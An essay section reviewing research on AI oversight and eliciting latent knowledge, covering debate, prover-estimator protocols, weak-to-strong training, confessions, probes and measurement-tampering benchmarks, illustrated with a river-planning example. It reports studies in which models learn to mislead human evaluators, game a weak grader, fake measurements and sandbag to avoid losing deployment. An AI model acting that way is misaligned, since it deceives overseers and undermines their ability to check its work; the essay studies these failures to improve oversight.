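Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer and the judge may ask it questions. A user of a planning oracle is normally in the same position as the judge in consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' mistakes arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent would have a reason to bring up.

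*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 human participants. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated questions on ten unfamiliar scientific and technical topics, such as US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic, to see whether debate corrected it.

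| Human judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One judge reads a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One judge hears a single consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Group of judges takes a weighted vote after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both debate results were statistically significant, but judges who ignored the debate and tossed a coin would also have risen from 41.3% to about 50%. The percentages in the first row fit a minimum of 92 judges. With that many, 53 would have been right after the debate, which isn't clearly better than tossing a coin. If the honest side wins only 58% of debates, training still rewards honesty on average, but a lie succeeds 42% of the time. The group vote is more encouraging for a town council. The researchers also asked some judges about a related question instead of the one debated. They describe the rise from 50.6% to 58.4% as a transfer of the benefit,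 but it was far from statistically significant.

Debate was less reliable when language models were the judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. These judges already knew most of the answers, so there were fewer errors for debate to correct and more right answers it could overturn.

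Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for a condition that predicts when debate helps. A stronger model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic commented on the solution and could agree or disagree with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge's score, out of 100, averaged how well it identified correct solutions and how well it identified incorrect ones. Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy on three of five pairs of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. The critic made no difference on the other two pairs.

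The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and when the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. In the two pairs with no benefit, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge did much less checking once a critic appeared. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Still, a council might likewise check a plan less carefully because a critic has already read it. The researchers also found that a single critique gave nearly all the benefit and that further rebuttals added nothing measurable. A planning oracle could therefore print one independent objection beneath each explanation with little extra work.

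These experiments used debate to help a judge, without training the debaters to win. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that did train them. Wells and colleagues improved accuracy on maths problems by training against a weaker judge, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less of this exploitation than standard training on AI feedback.

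### A flaw that neither side can find

In the example with 1,024 fields, the opponent won by saying which half contained the flooded one. Suppose instead that both systems know from the total volume of water that some field must flood, but neither can tell which. The proposer keeps dividing the fields into groups and claiming that each group is dry. An opponent that guesses at every step finds the flooded field in one of every 1,024 debates on average, and the proposer wins the rest.

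This is an obfuscated argument, one that contains a flaw neither side can locate. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the problem in 2020. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give the example of a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime. A dishonest debater can still split the possible factors into ranges and claim that each range contains none, and the honest debater would have to break a standard form of encryption to show which claim is false. The judge can't reject every long argument whose steps nobody has fully checked, because many of them are sound.

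An earlier answer was to make debaters write out their whole argument in steps that a person can judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater can always win with a manageable amount of computation. But for a complicated plan, the full argument may be far too long to write.

### Rewarding the right amount of doubt

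Prover-estimator debate relieves the opponent of having to find the flaw. A prover splits its claim into subclaims, and an estimator says how likely they are to be true, separately and together. The prover then picks one subclaim and says whether the estimate is too low or too high. Leaving out a scaling factor, it earns

reward = direction × (outcome − estimate)

where the direction is +1 for "too low" and −1 for "too high", and the outcome is 1 if the subclaim holds and 0 if it doesn't. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The process then repeats on the chosen subclaim. A person judges the outcome in the last round, and earlier rounds use the estimator's own probabilities for the next level of subclaims, which penalises it for being inconsistent.

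Suppose a claim is true only if ten subclaims are all true, and exactly one is false, but nobody can tell which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and the whole claim a 0% chance. If the prover picks a subclaim at random and says the estimate is too low, it earns 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 on average, so it gains nothing from the obfuscated argument.

Now suppose all ten subclaims are true, and a dishonest estimator gives the same figures. The honest prover can say "too low" about any of them and earn 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. That is a small reward for exposing an estimator that was completely wrong about the claim as a whole. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number *ρ*. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most *ε*, then

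probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ *ρ* × *ε*

A claim that depends on all ten of its subclaims has a *ρ* of 10. If two thirds of studies support a drug, the claim that most of them do has a *ρ* of 4, regardless of the number of studies. With *d* levels of subclaims, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an average payoff of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) if it can answer every subclaim. For three levels, this minimum is 1/256 when *ρ* is 4 and 1/10,000 when *ρ* is 10.

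The protocol therefore works best for conclusions that rest on many overlapping pieces of evidence. It works poorly for a claim like "All 1,024 fields stay dry", which a single wet field would make false. Halving the fields ten times gives a *ρ* of 2 at each level and a guaranteed payoff of only 1/2,048, so the protocol offers little improvement over guessing. Many safety claims have this form. If every argument the prover can find is too sensitive, the protocol rejects the claim even when it is true. This is cautious, but it could lead the town to reject a good plan.

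The guarantee against a dishonest prover requires an estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover. The bound on that extra power includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each level. Ten subclaims make this factor about a billion, so *q* has to be small. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but its construction uses the true answers, so in practice training would have to find one. The result holds on average, not for every question. A July 2026 revision corrects the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly.

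The theorem also treats the human judgement in the last round as the truth. If silt has blocked the gauge and everyone trusts its readings, the protocol will reward the answer that the fields are dry. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human errors among the problems they have not solved.

### Knowledge that no affordable explanation conveys

Christiano and colleagues point out that teaching people what the predictor knows could take too many resources, even with the help of honest AI assistants. This would remain a problem even if debate worked perfectly. It also affects amplification, a family of methods that break a hard task into smaller and smaller parts until a person can judge each one. Christiano had already studied other obstacles to debate and amplification, and he thought the most severe were those that arise even when the methods work as intended.

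The difficulty comes from how the predictor learned. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to improve its predictions, and nothing requires an adjustment to correspond to an idea that a person could learn. Christiano and colleagues see no reason why research that people can follow should reach the same knowledge with the same amount of computation. Suppose training the river predictor takes 100 units of computation, and developers can use another 10 for honest explanations. If training an assistant to explain how silt moves past the gauge would take 1,000 units, the council will not get that explanation.

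The opponent may have access to the predictor's knowledge that the gauge will fail, but no practical way to justify it. If it asserts that the gauge will fail, the proposer can deny it, and the council cannot distinguish the warning from an invented one. For this objection, *r* therefore equals *f*, and the game gives neither system a reason to reveal the truth. This problem differs from obfuscated arguments, where the steps are understandable but nobody can find the bad one.

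### Refusing plans that nobody can defend

A defender of debate can reply that the council doesn't have to learn everything the predictor knows, because it can refuse any plan whose advantages nobody can explain to it. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on debates between AI systems with a human moderator, the speaker hopes that people will rely on an answer only when it rests on something they fully understand, rather than defer to the model.

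Such a rule could catch the plan that blocks the gauge, because it puts the burden of proof on the system proposing the plan rather than on the person who suspects a problem. The opponent asks why this version bends the river near the gauge when a simpler version does not. If the proposer has no reason that the council can follow, the council rejects the plan without discovering the silt. The proposer might answer that the bend protects the bridge, but the opponent can challenge that claim and an engineer can check it.

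The rule would also reject some good plans, such as a channel that would protect both the town and the farms for reasons too complicated to explain. People don't need to understand why a plan works if they can easily test it, as they can with a new protein in a laboratory, but the council can't build a trial levee.

Christiano and colleagues considered avoiding AI systems that choose incomprehensible plans by their predicted results. They worry that such systems will be very effective, which would give someone a strong incentive to build them despite the risks. This is a good reason to keep looking for a way to elicit latent knowledge, but the worry is about what other people will do. A council that insists on a defensible plan is still safer from the blocked gauge, although it may have to live with its current flood risk for longer.

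## Evidence: do systems trained on human judgement report what they know?

Christiano and colleagues think a model that learns to answer honestly where people can check its answers may not stay honest where they can't, because a human simulator fits the checkable labels just as well. Yudkowsky worries that a capable enough system will simulate human judgement instead of answering honestly. Developers who trust the baseline strategy expect the model to stay honest even where people can't check.

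Experiments can show which reporter ordinary training produces, at least for existing models, while theoretical arguments cannot. An experiment tests this directly only if the model knows the right answer, its supervisors don't, and the researchers have some other way to find it out. Most experiments so far fail to meet at least one of these conditions. The work from 2023 and 2024 also used models far weaker than current ones, so its experimental designs are more useful than its exact figures.

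### Raters who approve more and judge worse

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how training a model for human approval affects the people who judge it. They used two small open models and two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it, and an evaluator had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a program, and an evaluator had ten minutes to test it.

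Evaluators were too expensive to use during training, so the researchers used stand-ins for their approval. One reward model for the reading task imitated people's judgements of such arguments, and another imitated the preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare replies from two models. For programming, the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because evaluators in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests on average. People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which.

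| What training rewarded | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading: general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming: two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. After the first kind of training, evaluators who read the model's argument on the reading task were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than guessing at random between the task's two answers.

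Error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of evaluators in the three set-ups, so the effect doesn't seem to come from a few gullible people. However, the programming result rests on ten students and only just reaches statistical significance. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model became more accurate and people missed its mistakes far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the effect.

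The trained models learned to quote selectively from the passage, invent more plausible statistics and keep their arguments consistent. Their programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on running tests. In one example, both the trained model and the earlier model wrote incorrect programs. The trained model's program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3%, and its clear structure made the error easy to find.

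This is strong evidence against using approval as an objective for explanations. Nobody had asked these models to mislead anyone, and a council with an evening to read about a levee is in much the same position as the evaluators. But it is weaker evidence about the human simulator, because Wen and colleagues did not establish that the models knew their wrong answers were wrong. A small model can easily write a faulty program without being able to recognise the fault. The experiment also covered only two tasks, and evaluators with more time might have caught more of the errors.

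### How much of a supervisor's error gets through

The year before, an OpenAI team had tried to create the missing condition by replacing the human supervisor with a weak model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do. Their measure is

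share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where each term is an accuracy. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that only imitates its supervisor recovers nothing.

Students nearly always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of it under the weakest supervisors, but over 40% when student and supervisor were closer in size. The third task, predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people would prefer, is the closest of the three to grading explanations, and students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on it.

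So the students learned something beyond their supervisors' labels, but they also copied some of the errors. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70 of 100 questions. A student that always gives the true answer will agree with it 70 times. If the student agrees 80 times, it must have copied at least 10 mistakes. Burns and colleagues found agreement higher than the supervisor's accuracy in all three tasks, often noticeably higher.

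The researchers also tracked how the copying developed during training. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its true accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the training data once. On the language tasks, stopping at the peak would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap, but finding the peak required the true answers, which developers won't have. The researchers expect this kind of training to end in perfect imitation of the supervisor if data is unlimited, as the arithmetic of labelling errors also suggests.

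More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, even though training rewarded copying and they had more capacity to do it. Adding a term to the objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the label, helped further. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The term works like a regulariser, favouring what the model already represents, and here it reduced imitation. It did not help in every case and sometimes made results worse.

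Burns and colleagues also tested a version of the idea that developers might keep a system honest by improving it in small steps. They trained a slightly larger model on the weak labels, used it to label data for an even larger one, and so on. This helped with chess, but it helped only a little in early trials on the language tasks and did not help in predicting people's preferences.

The researchers name the human simulator as one reason to study copying, but they give two reasons why their set-up may make this failure look easier to avoid than it is. A large language model is trained on an enormous amount of text by people, so it probably represents what people believe well. It is much less likely to represent the peculiar mistakes of a small model. Imitating a human supervisor could therefore be easier than imitating the supervisors in these tests. Results from Wen and colleagues provide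 some support for this concern, since their models found weaknesses in real people through a rough stand-in for human judgement.

The other reason is that the text also contained correct answers to questions like those in the tests. With five correct examples in the prompt, the largest models could do many of the language tasks about as well as they could after training. By contrast, a planning oracle may learn how silt moves around a gauge only by predicting sensor readings, and perhaps no one has ever put that knowledge into words.

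### Rewarding a model for admitting what it did

Some recent methods keep the imperfect judge but change what it judges. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) introduced one such method as an early proof of concept. After answering, the model writes a confession, a second text that lists what a good answer should have done and says whether the answer did it. The confession earns a separate reward based only on its honesty. Admitting to cheating on the task does not reduce the model's reward for the task.

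In a follow-up, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why they expect this to work even with a judge that the model can fool. Suppose a programming problem is so hard that an honest attempt passes with probability 10%, while a trick passes with probability 50%. Training will favour the trick. But the confession has different odds:

honesty pays if *P*(judge verifies an honest admission) > *P*(judge believes a false denial)

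Even if the judge would believe half of all denials, it can probably verify more than half of admissions, because the model can point to the line of code that contains the trick. The judge then only has to confirm that one fault instead of searching the whole program.

OpenAI tested this with a task that asked for sentences of exact lengths, such as alternating between 12 and 18 words. The judge was a weak model that counted badly. The model in training learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words, and the judge became worse at noticing failures. The same judge graded the confessions, yet their accuracy when the model had failed rose to nearly 100%.

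This is a better test of honesty than the approval experiments, because the model had learned to fool its judge about the answer and still told the truth in the confession. It also needed no correct labels for the confessions. But the supervisor's ignorance was easy to fix, because anyone can confirm a word count once somebody points to the sentence. The inequality may fail for the blocked gauge. If the council cannot follow why a bend in the river makes the gauge read low, it can verify "this plan blocks the gauge" no more easily than a denial.

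The reward for the confession also must not depend on what people do after reading it. If the council rejects the plan because of a confession, and the system loses reward for rejected plans, then admitting the fault will again lower its reward.

Follow-up tests used situations outside the training data. Where a model had misbehaved, training generally made it more likely to admit that the misbehaviour had caused it to fail an objective. Confessions appeared to get worse in one test for sandbagging, or deliberately scoring badly, in which the instructions warned that a score above 50% would stop the model's deployment. Barak and colleagues read these cases and found that most were borderline, with the model admitting that it gave wrong answers but not that it did so to stay below the threshold. A judge can check such a motive less easily than a wrong answer.

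Models also missed more faults when they were confused than when they cheated on purpose. The confession covers only a fixed list of points, so a model may give answers to "questions we ask, but not to questions we did not know to ask for". A confession could omit the farmland for the same reason the explanation did.

### Telling the model how good its grader is

Harris, Corra and colleagues (August 2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, keep the flawed reward but tell the model about the flaw. To each training example they add a description of the grader's traits, such as how easily it gives in to a user. After training, they describe a strict grader and hope the model behaves accordingly.

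They tested this on one-digit addition. A user claims, for example, that 3 + 4 = 8, and the model has to say whether the claim is correct. The reward depends on a number *s* between 0.5 and 1.5, which measures how much the grader likes agreement:

| | Model says "correct" | Model says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | 1 or *s*, whichever is larger | 0 |
| The claim is false | *s* | 1 |

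A grader with an *s* of 1.4 gives a higher reward for agreeing with the false sum than for correcting it. During training, the model's input includes a label stating the level of *s*. In the final test, the label states a level of 0%, which did not appear in training.

The model agreed with 47.4% of false claims before training, 47.9% after training without labels, and 21.6% after training with labels. Training without labels therefore failed to remove the fault but did not cause it. Training with shuffled labels did not reduce agreement, so the extra text alone does not explain the improvement. The 21.6% is an average over nine runs. Six learned to respond to the label, and the other three agreed with false claims about as often as before.

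The reward formula makes the result weaker evidence of a solution to the human-simulator problem. During training, the true answer earned more than the false one whenever *s* was below 1, and the model could tell from the label when this was the case. The model was therefore trained directly to contradict users when the grader was strict, and the test measured the same behaviour with a slightly stricter grader. If the values of *s* were evenly spread, a model that couldn't see the label would have earned 1 on average for either answer to a false claim, which may be why training without labels changed so little.

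In a second experiment, on political balance, Harris and colleagues trained a model on slanted articles and then asked it to be unbiased. Labels raised the share of even-handed responses from 49.8% to 64.8%, but the model had scored 82.0% before any of this training. Another language model graded the responses.

To help the council, the method would need a description of a grader who knows about the silt. A model that reads "this grader can't be fooled" might report what its predictor contains, or it might simulate a very careful human inspector. Every supervisor in the training data knows less than the predictor, so both policies fit that data. Testing the model on single-digit sums can't distinguish them, because a careful person also gets those right.

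### Why a probe can pick up what people would believe

Researchers can also try to bypass the model's words with a probe, a small classifier that predicts an answer from the network's activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers hope the activations still track the truth even if training has taught the model to write something else.

But somebody has to choose the probe's weights. If they come from labels that people can check, the probe is a very simple reporter and has the same problem as other reporters. Suppose the river predictor stores two numbers for each plan. The number *t* is +1 if the fields stay dry and −1 if they flood. The number *m* is +1 if the gauge will read low and −1 if it will read high. On every plan the engineers can check, the gauge works, so *t* and *m* are equal. A probe can therefore use either number, or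 any positive mixture of the two, and make no errors on these plans.

The mixture it learns depends on how strongly the network represents each number. Suppose the activations are *t* and 3*m*, because the network was trained to predict gauges and represents them more strongly. With the usual penalty on large weights, training sets the two weights in the ratio 1 to 3, which gives, up to a constant,

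score = 1 × *t* + 3 × 3*m* = *t* + 9*m*

An ordinary dry field scores 10. A flooded field with a blocked gauge scores −1 + 9 = 8, so the probe also classifies it as dry. If the network had represented the fields three times as strongly as the gauge, the score would be 9*t* + *m*, and the same flooded field would get −8. The engineers can't tell these two probes apart using only the plans they understand.

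The same thing can happen with beliefs. If *m* stands for what people would conclude, the first probe is a human simulator made from two weights.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models to test whether a trained probe detects the correct answer or what the model is about to output. They trained each model to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in a question and to make systematic mistakes when the name was "Bob". In one of their 12 sets of questions, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. The researchers trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. They point out that the training questions were consistent with either kind of probe.

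The probes mostly found the correct answer. The researchers scored them by AUROC, the probability that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method averaged 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. Probes trained on Bob's own answers scored 0.53, and probes trained and tested on Alice's scored 0.87, so the method recovered about 75% of the difference between those two scores. When the questions were no harder than those in training, it recovered 89%.

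Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked the model's upcoming output. Mallen and colleagues got their best results by using the earliest layer that was nearly as informative as any other on the easy questions. Developers could apply this rule without knowing the answers to the hard questions.

They also tested methods that find a direction without labels, by requiring a statement and its negation to get opposite answers. These methods rarely followed the model's output, but they were less accurate. Fitting one to all the questions instead of only the easy ones cut its recovered share from 54% to 15%. A detector for unusual activations, a simple method related to the Alignment Research Center's anomaly detection, distinguished Bob's cases from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. It did worse on the sets where the model hardly behaved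 differently for Bob, so it probably responded to more than the name.

These results favour the optimists, but the experiments had limits. The models had learned the answers to Alice's questions from correct labels, so they had once been trained to output the truth. Bob's errors followed simple rules, and a single word triggered them. People also knew the answer to every question. Mallen and colleagues accept the last limit because nobody can score a probe on a question without a known answer, and they use easy questions to stand in for the ones people can check.

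### Measurements that all agree and are all wrong

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to the blocked gauge. It contains four sets of examples in which several measurements are supposed to show whether something happened. One set turns the SmartVault into short computer programs. A protector and a robber take turns changing a vault that starts with a diamond in it, and three checks then report the shine, hardness and description of the vault's contents. In some programs, the diamond is gone, but someone has left a rock of the same hardness and altered the other two checks, so all three still report a diamond.

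The model learns to predict the results of the checks. Researchers then look for a way to distinguish cases where the diamond is there from cases where the checks pass but the diamond is missing. They may use a trusted set of simple programs that contain no tampering, and they use the true answers for the other programs only for scoring.

As in the example with *t* and *m*, Roger and colleagues expect trouble because a network that predicts the checks must contain a direction for "all the checks will be positive" but may not contain one for the diamond itself. In the stories in their second dataset, an artificial intelligence has to earn a profit and sometimes fakes its bank records instead. Probes trained on the trusted stories scored below 0.5, which means they ranked fake successes above real ones more often than not. A classifier trained on the true labels was nearly perfect, so the stories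 contained the answer.

Other methods did better by using the tampering itself. When some checks are positive and others negative, something has probably gone wrong, so one method trains a probe to recognise these partly successful fakes and then uses it to look for complete ones. It was the best method on the stories, though still far from the classifier with true labels. In the vault, four methods beat the simple ones. The paper's text reports that none of the four came close to the classifier with true labels, but its summary table shows that all of them did. In a set of programs with tests that wrong programs could pass, no method closed much of the gap to that classifier.

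The score also makes a probe look more useful than it is. In the river example, an ordinary dry field scored 10 and a flooded field with a blocked gauge scored 8. If every case looked like one of these, the probe would rank them perfectly and have an AUROC of 1, even though it calls both fields dry. Roger and colleagues did not try to find the threshold that would separate the two, and a council couldn't find it without some cases of known tampering.

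These results come from small models, and the researchers wrote the tampering into the examples by hand. The results still give a reason for caution about the quirky models. Probes found the truth when researchers had trained it into the model directly, but often missed it when the model had learned only to predict measurements, as a planning oracle's predictor would.

Wen and colleagues improved a probing method that had caught deliberately sabotaged programs almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.3%. On their own model, which had learned to write misleading programs through ordinary training, the improved method did little better than chance. The model may not have known that its programs were wrong, or it may have known and the probe may have been applied in the wrong place. Their experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but either way, a probe's success on faults that researchers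 plant is weak evidence that it will catch the faults that training produces.

### A method that needs the answer first

A more recent paper reports much better results. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MechELK*, claim to bring out hidden knowledge with an average accuracy of 84.7%, in three steps:

1. Compare the network's activations when a question comes with the correct answer and when it comes with wrong ones, and find the layer and features that differ most.
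2. Keep the features that make the correct answer more probable when somebody strengthens them.
3. Strengthen those features while the model answers the question.

Every step requires the correct answer as an input, so the council can't learn anything from the procedure that it doesn't already know. If an engineer who trusts the blocked gauge enters "the fields are dry" as the correct answer, the procedure will search for features that make the model output that answer, and will probably find some.

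The paper's definition of latent knowledge doesn't prevent this. It counts a model as knowing an answer if some weighted sum of its activations ranks that answer above the alternatives. An activation consists of thousands of numbers, and a question here might have four possible answers, so suitable weights almost always exist for any of the four, including the false ones. The paper also offers a proof that features passing the second step establish knowledge, but an answer can become more probable, say from 1% to 2%, without becoming the model's most probable answer.

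The figures also raise doubts. The paper reports averages of 84.7% for its own method, 78.5% for an earlier method that uses no labels and 75.6% for a simple probe, but the entries in its main results table average 83.4%, 74.0% and 68.4%. It also credits the problem of eliciting latent knowledge and the earlier method to Mallen and colleagues, who took them from other people's work. At best, Park and colleagues show that somebody who knows the right answer can push a model towards it, while the optimists and their critics disagree about supervisors who don't know the right answer.

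### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive experiment would need a model that has learned something its supervisors don't know, an independent source for the truth, and a reporter whose training never used that source. Chess endgames could meet these conditions on a small scale. Computers have worked out the result of perfect play for positions with up to seven pieces, so anyone can look up the correct answer.

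Researchers could train one network on its own games, which would teach it to play endgames better than ordinary club players, and on a large collection of club games, which would teach it what those players think. This would address both reservations about weak-to-strong training, because the network would model its supervisors' mistakes well and much of its knowledge would not come from human examples. Club players would then answer questions such as "Can White force a win?", and the researchers would train a reporter or a probe on their answers.

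The test would use positions where club players are confident and wrong, and where the network's own forecast is right and guides its moves. Given 1,000 of these, a direct translator should answer nearly all correctly and a human simulator almost none. The researchers would have to keep the true results out of every decision about the method, including which layer to read and when to stop training. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against true answers many times during development, although they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks to limit the effect of this.

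They would also need a second test in which a search program picks the positions that the reporter rates most highly, since a reporter that is honest on typical positions could still fail on these.

If the reporter repeated the club players' mistakes, that would show that ordinary training can produce a human simulator, and developers could use the same set-up to test regularisers. If it gave the true results, the optimists would have the evidence they now lack, though only for a network of that size. Christiano and colleagues could fairly reply that a larger network might still switch to imitation, so the researchers would have to repeat the test with larger networks to see whether the reporter copied more or fewer mistakes.

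A chess test would not cover predictors whose concepts don't match human ones, because "White can force a win" has the same meaning in the network as it does for the players. To test such a predictor, researchers could use river models and past floods, and withhold the surveys of the fields made after the floods from everyone who trains or adjusts the reporter.

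## Evidence: do explanations that help people predict a system give its real reasons?

Simulatability is how well a person given an explanation can predict what a system will do. It is a convenient objective because anyone can check the prediction by running the system again, whereas a reporter's answers are hard to check because nobody can see the predictor's knowledge. It works like the objective that rewards accurate beliefs, except that the user forecasts the system's next output instead of a flood. Scoring the forecast requires no human labels and no gauge that silt could block.

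Suppose a planner recommends a levee whenever it forecasts a low reading on the downstream gauge. It could explain this rule, or it could falsely claim to recommend a levee whenever the fields will stay dry. Suppose also that in two of 100 towns, silt blocks the gauge, so it reads low even though the fields flood. A councillor who believes the false explanation, and can tell which fields will flood, correctly predicts the planner's decision for 98 towns. A councillor who hears the true rule has to work out what each gauge will read. If they get five wrong, they predict only 95 decisions correctly, so training on simulatability will favour the false explanation.

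Testing more towns with blocked gauges would reverse this. Simulatability is a sound objective if people must know a system's real reasons to predict it well on the cases developers think to test. Otherwise, an explanation can satisfy the objective without giving those reasons.

### Measuring what an explanation adds

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used two tests, both adapted from an earlier proposal by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim:

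- In forward simulation, the user studies some explained examples and then predicts the system's output for new inputs.
- In counterfactual simulation, the user sees an input, the system's output and an explanation, and predicts what the system will output for a changed version of that input.

People can often predict a system without any explanation, so the useful quantity is

gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without them

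Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide this by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the gain is 5 points and the normalised gain is 25%.

An explanation can also raise accuracy by giving away the answer. "I chose the levee because it was the best option" makes the output obvious without giving any real reason. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, correct for this. They count an explanation as leaking if an observer who sees it without the question can still name the output. They then calculate the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and average the two:

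adjusted gain = ½ × (gain from leaking explanations + gain from the others)

Suppose 80 out of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 20 points, while the other 20 don't leak and lower it by 10 points. The ordinary gain is 14 points, but the adjusted gain is 5. Hase and colleagues do not treat leaking as a fault in itself. They estimate that human-written explanations leaked about 85% of the time on one set of questions and 97% on another.

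### Studies with human readers

Hase and Bansal tested 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of two classifiers, one that labeled film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. They made their predictions before and after seeing explanations, and gave 2,166 responses in all. The researchers chose inputs on which the classifiers were wrong half the time, because students could otherwise have scored well just by giving the correct label.

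Of the five kinds of explanation, only LIME and prototypes clearly helped. LIME changes an input in many small ways, records the outputs and fits a simple weighted sum to them. It raised people's accuracy on the income data by 11 points. A prototype is a typical example that the classifier matches to the input. Showing one raised people's accuracy on changed inputs by nearly 10 points. The researchers grouped the same responses in two ways, making 20 comparisons, so about one false positive would be unsurprising.

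These two results point to different answers on whether explanations that help people predict a system give its real reasons. The prototype does decide the output, because the researchers built that classifier to choose the class of the nearest prototype. LIME estimates which parts of the input affect the output, which is one kind of real reason. But it doesn't use the network's internals, so two networks that reach the same outputs in quite different ways would get the same explanation.

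Explanations in ordinary language might do better, because they can state a general rule. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call the share of such expectations that turn out to be correct the explanation's precision:

precision = correct predictions / questions for which the explanation implies an answer

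On yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% to 84%, where guessing would give about 50%. Chen and colleagues did not measure how well readers would have done without the explanations, so these figures don't show that the explanations helped. In one example, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork. It then said it was not hard to find pork belly there.

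Readers also rated each explanation's plausibility, meaning how factually correct and coherent it seemed. Plausibility barely correlated with precision (0.012), although the raters agreed with each other reasonably well (0.388). Hase and Bansal likewise found no evidence that students' ratings predicted which explanations would help them. Hase and colleagues found that the best predictor of people's ratings was whether the explanation gave away the answer. Training for approval therefore seems unlikely to produce explanations that help people predict a system.

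In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions, before and after reading its explanations. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could easily be chance with about 700 questions. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, though some of that may come from seeing each question twice. Participants did well when the explanation stated a rule that GPT-4 also applied to the new question. In other cases, a plausible detail misled them. For example, one participant reasoned that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous because it had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. GPT-4 is now old, and a stronger model might state its rules more reliably.

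### Explanations that make people agree

A user of a planning oracle needs to know when to reject its advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people can do this. With advice from an AI, 1,626 people judged beer reviews or book reviews, or answered law school admission questions. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, so following it blindly would not give the best result.

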